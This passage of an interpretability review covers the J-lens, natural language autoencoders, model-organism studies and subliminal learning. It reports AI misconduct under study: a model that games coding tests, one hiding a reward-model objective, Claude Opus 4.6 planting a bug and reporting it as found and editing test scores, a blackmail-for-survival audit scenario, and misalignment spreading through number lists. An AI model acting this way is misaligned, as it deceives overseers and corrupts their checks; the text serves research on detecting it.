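This would also explain why later positions help, since "basketball" is unlikely directly after "Jordan" but likely a little further on. On the tests of intermediate concepts, versions of the J-lens that use only one position do only slightly better than the logit lens. Nanda also suggests that training may settle on the output direction because the different parts of the model need a common convention, and the direction for saying a word is an obvious candidate.

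If this account is right, the J-lens only approximates the model's working memory. It should work best on concepts that have a short name and that many parts of the model use. It could miss a concept that only one part of the model writes and only one other part reads, because those two parts don't have to use the shared direction.

### A replication on Qwen

Nanda, working with Blank and Agam Bhatia, reproduced several of the findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from Alibaba. They used 25 texts of 128 tokens instead of 1,000, and left out the first four tokens of each because their hidden states were unusually large. Using fewer texts greatly reduced the computation needed to build the lens, because calculating J takes one backward pass (the procedure that training uses to trace effects back through the network) for every dimension of the hidden state, repeated for each text. Gurnee and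 colleagues had already found that 10 texts were enough for the J-lens to outperform the other two lenses. Once J is calculated, a reading takes one extra matrix multiplication per layer.

The team also reported a new finding about Qwen's many Chinese tokens, some of which express in one token what takes several in English. After "the drummer boy marched in line," and a line break, the J-lens gave tokens such as 什么意思 ("what meaning") and 这句话 ("this sentence"), and then words for "song" or "poem". The line could be ordinary prose until the break suggests verse. When the researchers added text that made the genre clear, the Chinese tokens became much rarer and words for the genre appeared earlier. The J-lens also gave these tokens for crossword clues, wordplay and tweets, but much less often for Wikipedia articles.

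Subtracting these tokens' J-lens vectors from the hidden states made the model worse at identifying what kind of text it was reading, so the tokens may mark a step where the model resolves an ambiguity. The team calls the result preliminary. The tokens might accompany confusion without helping to resolve it, and subtracting vectors can damage a model in ways unrelated to what the tokens mean. The example still shows that J-lens readings depend on the tokenizer. An English-only vocabulary would have had no single token for "what does this mean", and the same step might have gone unnoticed.

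### What a list of words leaves out

Gurnee and colleagues list their J-lens's dependence on single tokens as a limitation. The lens shows "prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads, as the separate words "prompt" and "injection", and it shows "photosynthesis" only as "phot". An abstract concept such as misalignment may be spread so thinly across many tokens that none ranks highly.

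A list also does not show how concepts relate to each other. If "user", "assistant" and "lying" all rank highly, a reader cannot tell whether the model is lying to the user or suspects the user of lying. At some positions, the top tokens make no sense. Gurnee and colleagues do not know whether these tokens are noise, concepts without a one-token name or meaningful readings that people fail to recognise, and they have not measured how often such tokens appear.

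A word in the J-lens is good evidence that the model has the concept available to talk about, but weaker evidence of why. In experiments where the model copied a sentence, mentioning a concept somewhere in the prompt was enough to bring it into the J-lens on most trials, even without an instruction to think about it. In another experiment, researchers showed the model JavaScript and told it to imagine that the code was Python. The word "python" rose in the J-lens, but a probe for Python code, restricted to the part of the hidden state outside the J-space, barely responded. Conversely, a past-tense sentence strongly activated a probe for tense while "past" stayed far down the J-lens ranking.

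### Concepts longer than one token

The simplest way around the one-token limit is to describe a concept with several tokens. Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, do this for models that process both images and text. They read a concept through a set of related tokens, which captures it better than its name alone. When they change the concept inside the model, larger sets generally affect the model's answers more. This suits broad concepts such as deception, but someone has to choose the set.

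It does not help to tell "black hole" from "black coffee", or from "hole black", since adding up the vectors of the parts ignores their order. Gurnee and colleagues' template lens gives a whole word or phrase its own vector. For each of about 12,700 common words, Claude wrote passages that ended just before the word would naturally come. The researchers averaged the hidden states at the end of these passages and calculated:

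t = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ_word − μ)

This is a difference in means, μ_word − μ, corrected by the covariance Σ of the hidden states, with a small term λI to keep the calculation stable. On prompts with an unspoken intermediate concept, the template lens did about equally well whether the concept was one token long or four, while the J-lens got much worse as concepts got longer. But like the tuned lens, the template lens tends to skip the intermediate concept and show the answer. It also covers only words listed beforehand, and each word takes a few hundred runs of the model.

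*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) describes Concept Lens, which doesn't use the fixed list. The method takes high-ranking tokens, such as "black", from a J-lens or R-lens and has the model complete them into candidate phrases, given the prompt. It then inserts each candidate into a fixed text, which contains an instruction to keep the candidate in mind followed by the unrelated sentence "The capital of France is Paris." It derives a vector for the candidate from the hidden states over that sentence and compares this vector with the original hidden state.

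Across 2,400 prompts and five open models, Concept Lens put the right phrase in the top ten 36.6% of the time with the J-lens and 54.5% with the R-lens, compared with 21.7% for the template lens. When Gong and colleagues added the right phrase to the candidates themselves, the rate rose to between 80.2% and 98.8%, depending on the model and lens. The main difficulty is therefore generating the right phrase as a candidate. The method might reveal information that is missing from a model's answers. In one example, the model gave the same answer, "Noor is the youngest", to two versions of a logic puzzle, one of which contained a contradiction. Concept Lens returned "contradiction between the statements" only for that version.

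### Describing a hidden state in sentences

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) goes further and describes a hidden state in whole paragraphs. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two copies of the model they want to study. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives a hidden state in place of a token's input embedding and writes a description of it. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to recover the hidden state. Training reduces the average squared error:

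loss = average of ‖h − reconstruction(description of h)‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, while the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to better reconstructions. The loss does not require the descriptions to be readable or true. To keep them readable, the researchers first train both copies on summaries of ordinary text and then penalise the verbalizer for drifting too far. The reconstructions explain 30 to 40% of the variance in hidden states after the first stage and 60 to 80% after the second.

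The descriptions can suggest explanations that would be hard to get from a list of tokens. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model persistently represented the user as a native Russian speaker, despite the English question. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language.

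The descriptions also contain made-up details. In an example about a rhyme in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the NLA attributes the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a text that does not contain it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find that false claims usually fit the text's general theme. For a text about a historical dynasty, for example, the NLA might name a king the text never mentions. The researchers therefore look for themes that recur over several neighbouring tokens and check them by other means. It is easy to check a claim about the text but much harder to check one about the model's reasoning.

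Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the training objective is at fault. A description succeeds if it lets the reconstructor identify the hidden state, which a false description can do. If the verbalizer always named the same king for texts about a dynasty, the reconstructor could learn to treat the name as a label for the dynasty and produce a good reconstruction from a wrong description.

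Consistent with this argument, Chen (2026) found in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* that as training goes on, the descriptions become more useful for predicting the model's behaviour but also contain more unsupported details. Chen's alternative, Flow-NLA, models the whole range of hidden states that would fit a description instead of a single best guess. On three families of open models, it kept the gains in usefulness and slowed the growth of invented details. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) developed extensions to NLAs, including ones meant to reduce false claims and to draw on hidden states from several layers and positions. They also found that long training can make NLAs worse at some auditing tasks, so a better reconstruction score doesn't guarantee a better tool.

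Gurnee and colleagues tried a compromise called the oracle lens. It also trains a model to write short phrases, but the reconstruction has to be a weighted sum of template-style vectors that stay fixed while the phrase-writer learns. This makes the phrases less likely to become a private code that only the reconstruction step can decode. It also makes the reconstruction worse, explaining about 31% of the variance on a somewhat different measure. For a piece of faulty code, the oracle lens returned "delete keys while iterating", which describes the bug, while the J-lens could return only separate words.

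An NLA generates hundreds of tokens for every hidden state it describes, so running it on every token of a long conversation takes too much compute to be practical. The J-lens needs little enough compute to run on every token, and a researcher can then use an NLA on the few positions where the J-lens's words look suspicious.

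## Signs of misalignment in internal token readings

A word such as "fraud" in a model's middle layers is evidence of misalignment only if it appears more often in misaligned models than in well-behaved ones. Researchers have tested this mainly by comparing model organisms, which are models deliberately given a flaw, with versions that lack the flaw.

### A model that learned to cheat at coding

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues applied the J-lens to a model that MacDiarmid and colleagues had trained to reward hack. Reward hacking means getting a high score in training without doing the task as intended, for example by tampering with the tests that check a program.

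The model first learned from synthetic documents describing specific ways to cheat. It then went through reinforcement learning on coding tasks, cheated on a large fraction of them, and became more broadly misaligned. Finally, safety training made it behave well in chat-like tests, but it still misbehaved as a coding agent. Gurnee and colleagues compared four checkpoints (saved copies of the model), one from after each of these three stages and a baseline that had neither the documents nor the reinforcement learning.

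The researchers gave each checkpoint 40 ordinary coding prompts. Half were requests for a function for the user's own system, and half included a test that the code had to pass. At the start of each reply, they counted how often words from a fixed list, including "fake", "trick", "fraud", "secretly" and "hidden", appeared among the J-lens's top ten tokens in the middle layers.

One prompt asked for a function to check credit-card numbers. The baseline's top tokens included "code", "request" and "prompt". The other three checkpoints gave "fake", "secretly", "fraud" and "deliberately", although the task gave no opportunity to cheat. Across all 40 prompts, the baseline produced almost none of the listed words, while the other checkpoints produced many. The difference was largest when the researchers forced the reply to begin with "I" and took the reading at that token, and smaller over the first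 20 tokens of replies that the model wrote freely.

The words were already common before reinforcement learning, when the model had only read about cheating, so part of the signal may reflect the subject of the documents rather than a disposition to cheat. Reinforcement learning then strengthened the signal and safety training weakened it, as one would expect if the words also reflect the disposition. Testing a model that had read documents condemning the same tricks would help distinguish between the two explanations.

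On prompts unrelated to coding, the J-lens showed no signal at any checkpoint. Gurnee and colleagues say this fits a model whose misalignment is specific to coding. That explanation suits the final checkpoint better than the one before it, which they describe as broadly misaligned, so the lens may have missed something at that earlier checkpoint.

### A model with a hidden objective

Marks and colleagues had trained the second model organism to believe that reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, have certain biases, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate or for answers that recommend bottled water. The organism learned to cater to these biases and to hide this from users.

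Gurnee and colleagues looked for the words "reward" and "bias" among the J-lens's top 25 tokens at the start of the reply. Some of their prompts touched on one of the biases ("Give me a recipe for banana bread"), some asked the model about itself, and others were unrelated ("What is 17 times 23?"). In the organism, the two words appeared consistently on all three kinds of prompt, and most often on those that touched on a bias. Neither word appeared on any prompt in a baseline model trained without the objective. The logit lens didn't show either word, even in the organism.

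Most of the other top tokens were ordinary words for a chatbot, such as "assistant" and "bot". An investigator who did not know about the objective would have had to notice "reward" and "bias" among them. That seems feasible, since neither word has much to do with banana bread. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda was very impressed by this result because many researchers had taken a while to find the objective when Marks and colleagues set it as an exercise. He was less impressed by the coding result, since he suspects that emergent misalignment is easy to detect because a prominent direction represents it.

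### Readings from audits of Claude

Gurnee and colleagues also used the J-lens on transcripts from Anthropic's safety audits of its own models. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Before the model had written anything, the J-lens gave "leverage" and the first part of "blackmail" for the emails about the affair, and "threat" and "survival" for the shutdown announcement.

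Yet in 180 runs of this kind of scenario, the unmodified model never attempted blackmail. The readings show that it detected an opportunity that was evident from the emails, but not that it was inclined to take it.

The readings from Claude Opus 4.6 more closely match what the model went on to do. When asked to find a bug in an operating system's kernel, the model failed, then decided to plant one and report it as a discovery. The J-lens gave "panic" at the comma where the model changed course, and "fake" at the verb "add", before the model had written any word related to deception. In another transcript, the model edited a file of test scores instead of improving the system the scores measured. The J-lens gave "manipulation" as the model typed the false values.

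The meaning of "fake" in a reading depends on context. In the kernel transcript, it referred to the model's own fabrication. In the blackmail scenario, it appeared early in the prompt, apparently because the model treated the situation as possibly staged. It also appeared in Claude Opus 4.5's readings when an auditor supplied made-up search results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team, which the model treated as a prompt injection. A monitor that flagged every "fake" would also have flagged a model for correctly detecting someone else's deception.

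A person or another model therefore has to interpret the words in context. Gurnee and colleagues tested whether an automated investigator could do this, using 18 claims about Opus 4.6's internal states in six transcripts. The investigator did about as well with the J-lens as with a natural language autoencoder (NLA) on four transcripts and clearly worse on two.

In one of those two, the model saw a rule that rewarded even numbers, and the user then asked for a random odd number. The model answered 42. The J-lens gave "reward", "contestant" and "rejection", which the investigator judged suggestive but inconclusive. The investigator scored 4.5 out of 10 on this transcript with the J-lens and 10 with the NLA. However, the correct answers came from an earlier study that used the NLA, so the comparison favours that method.

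### Features behind misaligned answers

Researchers can also read sparse autoencoder features as words by finding the unembedding vectors closest to a feature's direction. A large autoencoder has millions of features, so it is hard to decide which ones to read. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) selected the features that contributed most to misaligned answers.

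They started with an OpenAI model that had become broadly misaligned after training on inaccurate health information. From prompts that sometimes led to misaligned answers and sometimes to aligned ones, they collected 35 pairs, each with one answer of either kind to the same prompt. For each answer, they estimated how much less likely it would have been if a feature had only its average activity:

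attribution = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

Here a is the hidden state at one token of the prompt, ā is the average hidden state over many prompts, and d is the feature's direction. The gradient of the loss, g, measures how quickly the answer becomes less likely as each coordinate of a increases. A feature scores highly if it is more active than usual and its activity makes the answer more likely.

In the two-dimensional toy model, suppose the hidden state is (−0.5, 0), the average is (0, 0), and a feature points along (−1, 0). The feature's attribution is 0.40 for the answer "fraud" and −0.60 for "honest". Setting the feature to its average and recalculating the probability of "fraud" gives an exact value of 0.46, so the estimate of 0.40 is reasonable. The exact method needs a separate run for every feature, which would take too much compute for an autoencoder with two million features.

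Dupre la Tour and Mossing averaged the attributions over the prompt's tokens, subtracted the aligned answer's score from the misaligned one's, and averaged the differences over the pairs. Many of the 100 features with the largest differences were close to words that suggest misalignment. The closest word was "outrage" for the top feature, "murdering" for the second, "fraudulent" for the fourth and "immoral" for the fifteenth. To check that the features affected the model's answers, the researchers steered with each one. Steering changed the rate of misaligned answers for more of these features than for the 100 features whose activity differed most between the misaligned model and an aligned one.

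They repeated the procedure with 148 pairs on a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs inappropriately, and the same feature ranked first. Strengthening it in aligned models increased misalignment by 53% and inappropriate endorsement by 40%. But like the GPT-4o feature that responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, this feature is also active on ordinary text, especially long, heated political arguments.

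This method needs only one model, whereas most alternatives compare two. But it needs examples of the bad behaviour, so it is better at explaining misalignment someone has already noticed than at finding misalignment nobody suspects.

*Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models* (2025) describes similar features in two smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A researcher in Anthropic's fellows programme fine-tuned both on bad medical advice and measured how the average hidden state just before the reply had changed. The researcher compared this change with the directions of 131,072 features to shortlist 200 per layer, then picked ten from one layer of each model with help from descriptions written by Claude and a test of how far each feature shifted answers to multiple-choice questions.

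Llama's ten features included ones for manipulation, scams and prompts that ask a chatbot to play an evil character. Qwen's included ones for sarcasm and fictional villains. Their cosine similarities with the change ranged from about 0.08 to 0.14. These values are small, but the highest similarity among 131,072 random directions in a space of this size would be only about 0.07. Removing the ten features made misaligned answers significantly rarer but did not eliminate them.

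The researcher also trained the models on good medical advice as a comparison. In Llama, the ten features also rose surprisingly far after this training, though less than after training on bad advice. Someone who compared only the original model with the one trained on good advice could therefore have mistaken a harmless model for a slightly misaligned one.

Emergent misalignment may also arise without these features. Drake and Eberstadt (2026) identified a persona direction in Qwen2.5-32B, and removing it cut one model's rate of misaligned answers from 21% to 10%. Whether fine-tuning used the direction depended on the training method, so a low reading along it is weak evidence that a model is safe.

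### Comparing a model with its earlier self

If the original model is available, an investigator can look for whatever fine-tuning changed without first guessing the flaw. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, call their version of this the Activation Difference Lens. They ran both models on 10,000 random texts and averaged the difference between their middle-layer hidden states at each of the first five tokens:

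δ(j) = average of [h_finetuned(j) − h_original(j)], for token positions j = 1 to 5

The texts were unrelated to the fine-tuning, and after five tokens a model has hardly any context to respond to. Any consistent difference must therefore be something the fine-tuned model adds almost regardless of the input.

Minder and colleagues turned each difference into words with the logit lens and with Patchscope, which worked better. Patchscope inserts the difference vector into a prompt that shows tokens repeating, then records which token the model writes next. For a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, the top tokens included "stocks", "options" and "investments". The researchers also added the differences to the fine-tuned model's hidden states as it wrote, which produced text resembling its training data.

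The tests covered 33 model organisms, built on seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts, six were emergently misaligned, six played a game that required hiding a word, and one had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers. Between 20% and 80% of the top 20 Patchscope tokens were relevant to the training data, depending on the model and type of organism.

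To measure how useful this was, Minder and colleagues had GPT-5 investigate each organism and describe what the organism had been trained to do. Another model graded the descriptions from 1 to 5.

| What the investigator had | Questions it could ask | Organisms with grade 2 or higher | Organisms with grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
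| Conversation only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The activation differences clearly helped, but a grade of 2 is weak evidence that an investigator detected misalignment. For the emergently misaligned models, it required identifying either the training data's subject or that the advice was bad, so noticing that a model had been trained on medical data could be enough. GPT-5 recognised bad training data or odd behaviour in three of the six models without asking any questions.

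Minder and colleagues attribute the traces to overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can improve its predictions by representing baking all the time. In support of this, replacing the part of the hidden state along the difference with the original model's values made predictions worse on the fine-tuning data and, in two of the three models tested, better on ordinary text.

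Adding one unrelated document for every ten training documents substantially weakened the traces. With equal amounts of both, the investigator's average grade never rose above 2. Instruction tuning, which is much broader, left little or no trace. So the method is well suited to checking whether someone has narrowly fine-tuned an open model, but much less suited to finding a flaw that developed during a company's ordinary training.

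### Whether model organisms are too easy to read

Nanda, who also advised on the study of activation differences, raises the same concern about the J-lens results. He thinks training a model organism tends to distort its internals, for instance by keeping the subject of its fine-tuning constantly active. This might be why the model that catered to biased reward models showed "reward" next to an arithmetic question, and a model that had developed the same objective naturally might not show it.

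In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the training method matters. They gave two models with about 1 billion parameters three harmless quirks: believing false facts about cake baking, preferring Italian food, and mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to the military. They used seven methods to train each quirk, making 61 model organisms in all, and adjusted the training so that the different versions showed the quirk about equally often.

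How easily interpretability methods could find a quirk still depended heavily on the training method, and the ranking of training methods changed from quirk to quirk. In the most realistic one, the researchers worked the quirk into the model's original post-training data. The resulting models were among the hardest to read with activation oracles, which are language models that answer questions about another model's hidden states.

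The quirk was even harder to identify when a fresh model learned it from another organism's answers. Activation oracles identified it 16.3% of the time in these models, compared with 41.1% in directly trained ones. Szablewski and colleagues tested the J-lens and logit lens on a smaller sample and found a similar drop.

In eight comparisons, mixing in an equal amount of unrelated data made the oracles substantially less accurate in two, more accurate in two and about equally accurate in four, which does not confirm that unrelated data reliably hides a quirk. The two studies used different models, quirks and measures, so it is unclear which result is more typical. Results from small models trained to favor Italian food may also not carry over to large deceptive models. Even so, a detection rate measured on model organisms made in only one way is probably a poor estimate of how often the same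 method would catch naturally occurring misalignment.

### From a word to a disposition

A more basic problem is that a reading may reflect the topic of a conversation. *A topic detector, not a lie detector*, a forum post about a small pilot experiment, illustrates this. The pilot used a Chinese-developed model that often gives officially approved answers on subjects such as Taiwan. It paired 95 sensitive questions with harmless ones of the same form. For example, "Is Taiwan a sovereign, independent country?" was paired with the same question about Iceland. The J-lens signal was the strength of words relevant to the question but missing from the answer.

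For proper nouns, the signal separated the two sets with an AUC of 0.97. The AUC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This high AUC is weak evidence that the signal detects concealment, because questions about China that touched on nothing sensitive produced 89% of the same signal. With all types of word included, the AUC was only 0.55.

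The experiment covered one model and one subject, and cost about $14 in computing. Its main lesson is that a control question needs to share the subject of the suspicious question. Otherwise, the test cannot show whether the model is lying about Taiwan or only thinking about it.

A detector should also be better than reading the transcript. In a forum comment under Nanda's review, one reader reported testing a publicly released J-lens for Qwen2.5-7B on a model organism that silently followed hints. The reader had preregistered the test and the margin by which the lens had to win. The lens scored 0.746 on new data, and a simple classifier based on word counts in the text scored 0.690. The gap was smaller than the required margin.

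On control inputs with no hidden behaviour, the lens scored 0.591, which the commenter counted as chance, although the interval ran from 0.532 to 0.659. This is one unreviewed result on a small model, but comparing a lens with word counts is a good test that most of the other studies lack. The comparison matters because, as *Lessons from building a model organism testbed* explains, a method that works by picking up visible behaviour is less likely to catch models that are good at hiding it, and those are the models for which developers would need an internal detector.

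Nanda concludes that the J-lens is more useful for generating hypotheses than for confirming them. He suspects it would raise many false alarms if used to monitor for hidden deception. The evidence so far supports this view. A J-lens reading of "reward" during an answer about arithmetic is a good reason to investigate a model, but we would need other evidence to establish what the model is trying to do.

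### What a false-positive rate would require

A false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that a detector flags. To measure it, researchers would have to fix the word list, layers and threshold beforehand, then run the detector on many cases known to be harmless. These should include crime novels, security work and discussions of AI safety, where words such as "fraud" and "hidden" are normal. The 40 coding prompts in Gurnee and colleagues' study are too few and too similar for this.

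Researchers also need to know the correct answer for each case, which for a lie detector depends on what the model believes. Cooney, Africa and Irving, in *Did you lie?*, show that many model organisms in earlier studies did not verifiably believe the opposite of what they said. A detector that failed to flag such a model may have been right, because the model may not have been lying.

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, poses the same measurement problem as misalignment, though it is not itself misalignment. Gurnee and colleagues measured it with a J-lens score for the words "fictional" and "simulation", minus the average score for 100 unrelated words. In transcripts of Opus 4.6, this score distinguished positions that an NLA-based method had flagged from other positions with an AUC of 0.853. The two methods therefore tend to agree, but they could share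 some mistakes.

In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) obtained a more direct label. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it believed it was being evaluated, and not to mention evaluation in its written reasoning. They then tried to predict the symbol from hidden states just before the model began to reason. The table gives each method's AUC on four sets of prompts.

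| Method | WildChat (real user chats) | BBH (reasoning questions) | EvalAwareBench | Triggers | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J-lens, best word list | 0.821 | 0.777 | 0.657 | 0.516 | 0.717 |
| J-lens, Anthropic's readout | 0.676 | 0.542 | 0.519 | 0.446 | 0.531 |
| Best linear probe | 0.794 | 0.850 | 0.512 | 0.527 | 0.661 |
| Activation oracle | 0.562 | 0.716 | 0.702 | 0.517 | 0.632 |

None of the methods is reliable, and even these scores somewhat overstate how well they work. The best word list was one of 22 J-lens readouts, so its lead may partly be luck. On BBH, the first word of the prompt alone predicted the symbol with an AUC of 0.973, so a method could score well there without detecting any awareness.

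The label has weaknesses too. The symbol mostly followed cues that a prompt was a test question, such as a multiple-choice format, and rarely appeared on safety tests unless the system prompt said that the model was being evaluated. Donnelly and colleagues also fitted all the methods to the original model rather than the retrained one. But the large gap between the two J-lens readouts suggests that performance depends heavily on the choice of words, so researchers need to choose the word list before they see the results.

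Even a low false-positive rate can be too high if misalignment is rare. The NLA-based method flagged 198 of about 94,000 positions in the Opus 4.6 transcripts. Suppose all 198 flags were correct, and another detector flagged the same positions plus 1% of the rest. It would raise about 940 false alarms, so more than four in five of its flags would be wrong. That might be acceptable for choosing which transcripts a person should read, but not for automatically shutting a model down.

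### Misalignment without a telltale word

Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that all misaligned reasoning appears in the J-lens. A model that had cheated on thousands of tasks might cheat as automatically as Claude kept track of line lengths, with nothing showing in the lens. If so, the signal could be strongest while a model is still working out how to misbehave, then fade with practice. The reward-hacking organism's signal grew during reinforcement learning, but it might fade with longer training.

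A plan could also depend on a concept that has no single-token name, or appear only in circumstances the auditors never test. The coding organism looked normal on every non-coding prompt. A model that misbehaved only after a particular date or password could look normal before that trigger.

A word-based detector may have the most trouble with a model that does harm without representing it as harm. For example, a model that has learned false medical claims as true would probably not represent "fraud" or "secretly" when it recommends the wrong dose. Its middle layers might represent only the drug's name and the number.

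## How a concept changes the probabilities of unrelated tokens

A concept can affect a model's output even when no word for it appears, because it can shift the probabilities of unrelated tokens. In the two-dimensional toy model, "owl" has the unembedding vector (0, 1) and the number token 087 has (0.2, 0.5). Adding (0, 1) to the hidden state (0.5, 0) raises the probability of "owl" from 0.23 to 0.40 and that of 087 from 0.25 to 0.27.

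### Why unembedding vectors overlap

A space with d dimensions can contain at most d directions at right angles to each other. LLaMA-2 has 32,000 tokens but only 4,096 dimensions, so many of its unembedding vectors must have nonzero dot products with each other. The model computes all 32,000 logits from the same 4,096 numbers, so it can't set them independently, a limit called the softmax bottleneck.

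Adding one token's unembedding vector to the hidden state changes a second token's logit by the dot product of the two vectors. The dot product is symmetric, so adding the second token's vector changes the first token's logit by the same amount. For "owl" and 087, the dot product is 0.5. Adding the vector of 087 to the hidden state (0.5, 0) raises the probability of "owl" from 0.23 to 0.29.

A higher logit does not guarantee a higher probability, because softmax divides each token's exponential by a total that also changes. Adding (0, 1) multiplies the exponential for 087 by 1.65 and the total by 1.56, so the probability of 087 rises only slightly. The logit of "honest" stays the same, but its probability falls from 0.38 to 0.24.

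Overlaps in real models are usually much smaller than in the toy model. Among 32,000 random vectors in 4,096 dimensions, the one closest to "owl" would have a cosine similarity of about 0.065 with it. An overlap this small would shift the probabilities too little to notice in one answer, but the shift might show up over thousands.

### Subliminal learning

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found that a model can pick up another model's traits from text that seems unrelated to those traits. They instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers, such as "285, 574, 384". They discarded every reply that broke a strict format, then fine-tuned a copy of the original model on the rest. This "student" never saw the instruction or any mention of owls, but its preference for owls rose substantially. The effect also occurred with other animals and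 with trees, and when the teacher wrote code or mathematical reasoning instead of numbers.

Misalignment spread in the same way. Students trained on a misaligned teacher's number lists became misaligned, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. In another experiment, a teacher fine-tuned on insecure code wrote out its reasoning on mathematics problems, and the researchers kept only reasoning that was correct and looked aligned. Students trained on this reasoning gave misaligned answers, while students of aligned teachers did not.

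Cloud and colleagues checked whether the filters had missed any hints of the traits by searching the data with language-model classifiers, showing examples to a model in its prompt, and reading many examples themselves. None of these methods reliably detected the traits. Stronger evidence against a missed hint is that transfer depended on the base model. Number lists from a teacher built on GPT-4.1 nano affected a student built on GPT-4.1 nano, but not one built on Qwen2.5. If the lists had contained a generally meaningful hint about owls, the Qwen2.5 student should have been able to learn from it too. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did affect each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint.

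Cloud and colleagues also proved that if the student and teacher start from the same weights, one sufficiently small step of gradient descent on any teacher output moves the student towards the teacher. The theorem does not explain how a preference for owls gets into a list of numbers.

### The entangled-token explanation

Zur, Loftus and colleagues (2025), in *It's Owl in the Numbers*, proposed that this happens because unembedding vectors overlap. They call tokens entangled if raising the probability of one also raises that of the other. On their account, the instruction to love owls makes "owl" more likely, which makes its entangled numbers more likely, so the teacher writes those numbers more often. The student learns to do the same, and this makes it more likely to write "owl".

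The toy model shows how this could work. Suppose it also has a token 412 with the vector (0.2, −0.5). At the hidden state (0.5, 0), 087 and 412 are equally likely. After adding (0, 1), 087 is about 2.7 times as likely as 412. To reproduce that ratio, a student has to raise the second coordinate of its hidden state by 1, because the vectors for 087 and 412 differ only in that coordinate. This also raises the logit of "owl" by 1.

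To find entangled numbers, Zur and colleagues told a model to like owls, asked for its favourite animal, and looked for the number tokens with the highest probability, which included 087. Without any fine-tuning, they then told the model to love the number 087. "Owl", which had a probability of about 1%, became one of the five most likely answers. Telling Qwen2.5-7B to love the number 23 raised its preference for cats from 1% to 90%. Prompting with a number worked for 12 of 18 animals, while subliminal learning had worked for seven. The two methods succeeded and failed on several of the same animals.

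For most animals, the entangled numbers were also more common in that animal's training lists than in the lists for other animals. When the teacher could not sample tokens with a probability below 5%, the success rate of subliminal learning for owls in GPT-4.1 nano fell from 60% to about 28%. Unlikely tokens therefore seem to account for only part of the effect.

The prompting test shows that the model links certain numbers with certain animals, but it doesn't show that the link lies in the unembedding vectors, because a number in the prompt enters through its input embedding and passes through every layer before it can influence the answer.

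### Evidence that entanglement is not the full account

Hadley and Gultepe (2026) point out in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* that shuffling the numbers within the teacher's replies destroys the signal. This should not happen if particular numbers carried the preference, because shuffling changes only their order.

A small logit-lens experiment on Llama 3.2 1B also raises doubts. The experimenter told the model to like one of ten animals and compared its logits with those under neutral instructions. The difference for the animal's own token grew through the layers, with an average slope of 0.18. For the numbers supposedly most entangled with each animal, the slope was almost flat, averaging 0.03. The instruction also tended to shift the logits of all number tokens by a similar amount, and a uniform shift doesn't change which number the model writes. The experiment was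 one night's work on a small model and took its list of entangled numbers from earlier work, so it is only suggestive. Tiny differences between numbers could still add up over thousands of lists.

The strongest evidence comes from *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, 2026), which compared what teachers with different biases would write at each position of the same list. At most positions, a cat-loving teacher and an owl-loving teacher would choose the same token, so that token carries no information about the animal. The teachers differed at only about 5 to 18% of positions, and the paper calls the tokens there divergence tokens. Students trained only on divergence tokens still acquired the bias, while students trained only on the other tokens acquired little or none of it.

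Schrodi and colleagues found that a bias could transfer without entangled tokens and without random sampling, which might leak the teacher's probabilities over many draws. Training a single early layer was enough to transfer a bias, but paraphrasing the prompts usually suppressed the transfer.

Entanglement may still influence how strongly a bias transfers. *Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models* (2026) reports that in Qwen2.5-7B, the geometry of entangled tokens predicted which answer letters transferred most strongly. But masking the divergence tokens reduced the shift to about a quarter of its size, which was within noise.

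The effect also depends on the details of fine-tuning. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Nief, Fu and colleagues varied the rank of the adapter, which is the number of independent directions it can add to a matrix's output. In Qwen2.5-7B, transfer was weak at low ranks, peaked at rank 8 for cats and rank 64 for eagles, and disappeared when they fine-tuned the whole model. Later experiments on the same model, with adjusted learning rates and up to a million examples, produced transfer at every rank and under full fine-tuning, so the paper's title is too strong.

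Another of Nief and colleagues' results is harder to explain with entangled tokens. At rank 32, a student that had learned from a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% with an empty system prompt. The unembedding vectors were identical in both tests, so their overlap cannot explain the difference.

### Transfer of a steering vector

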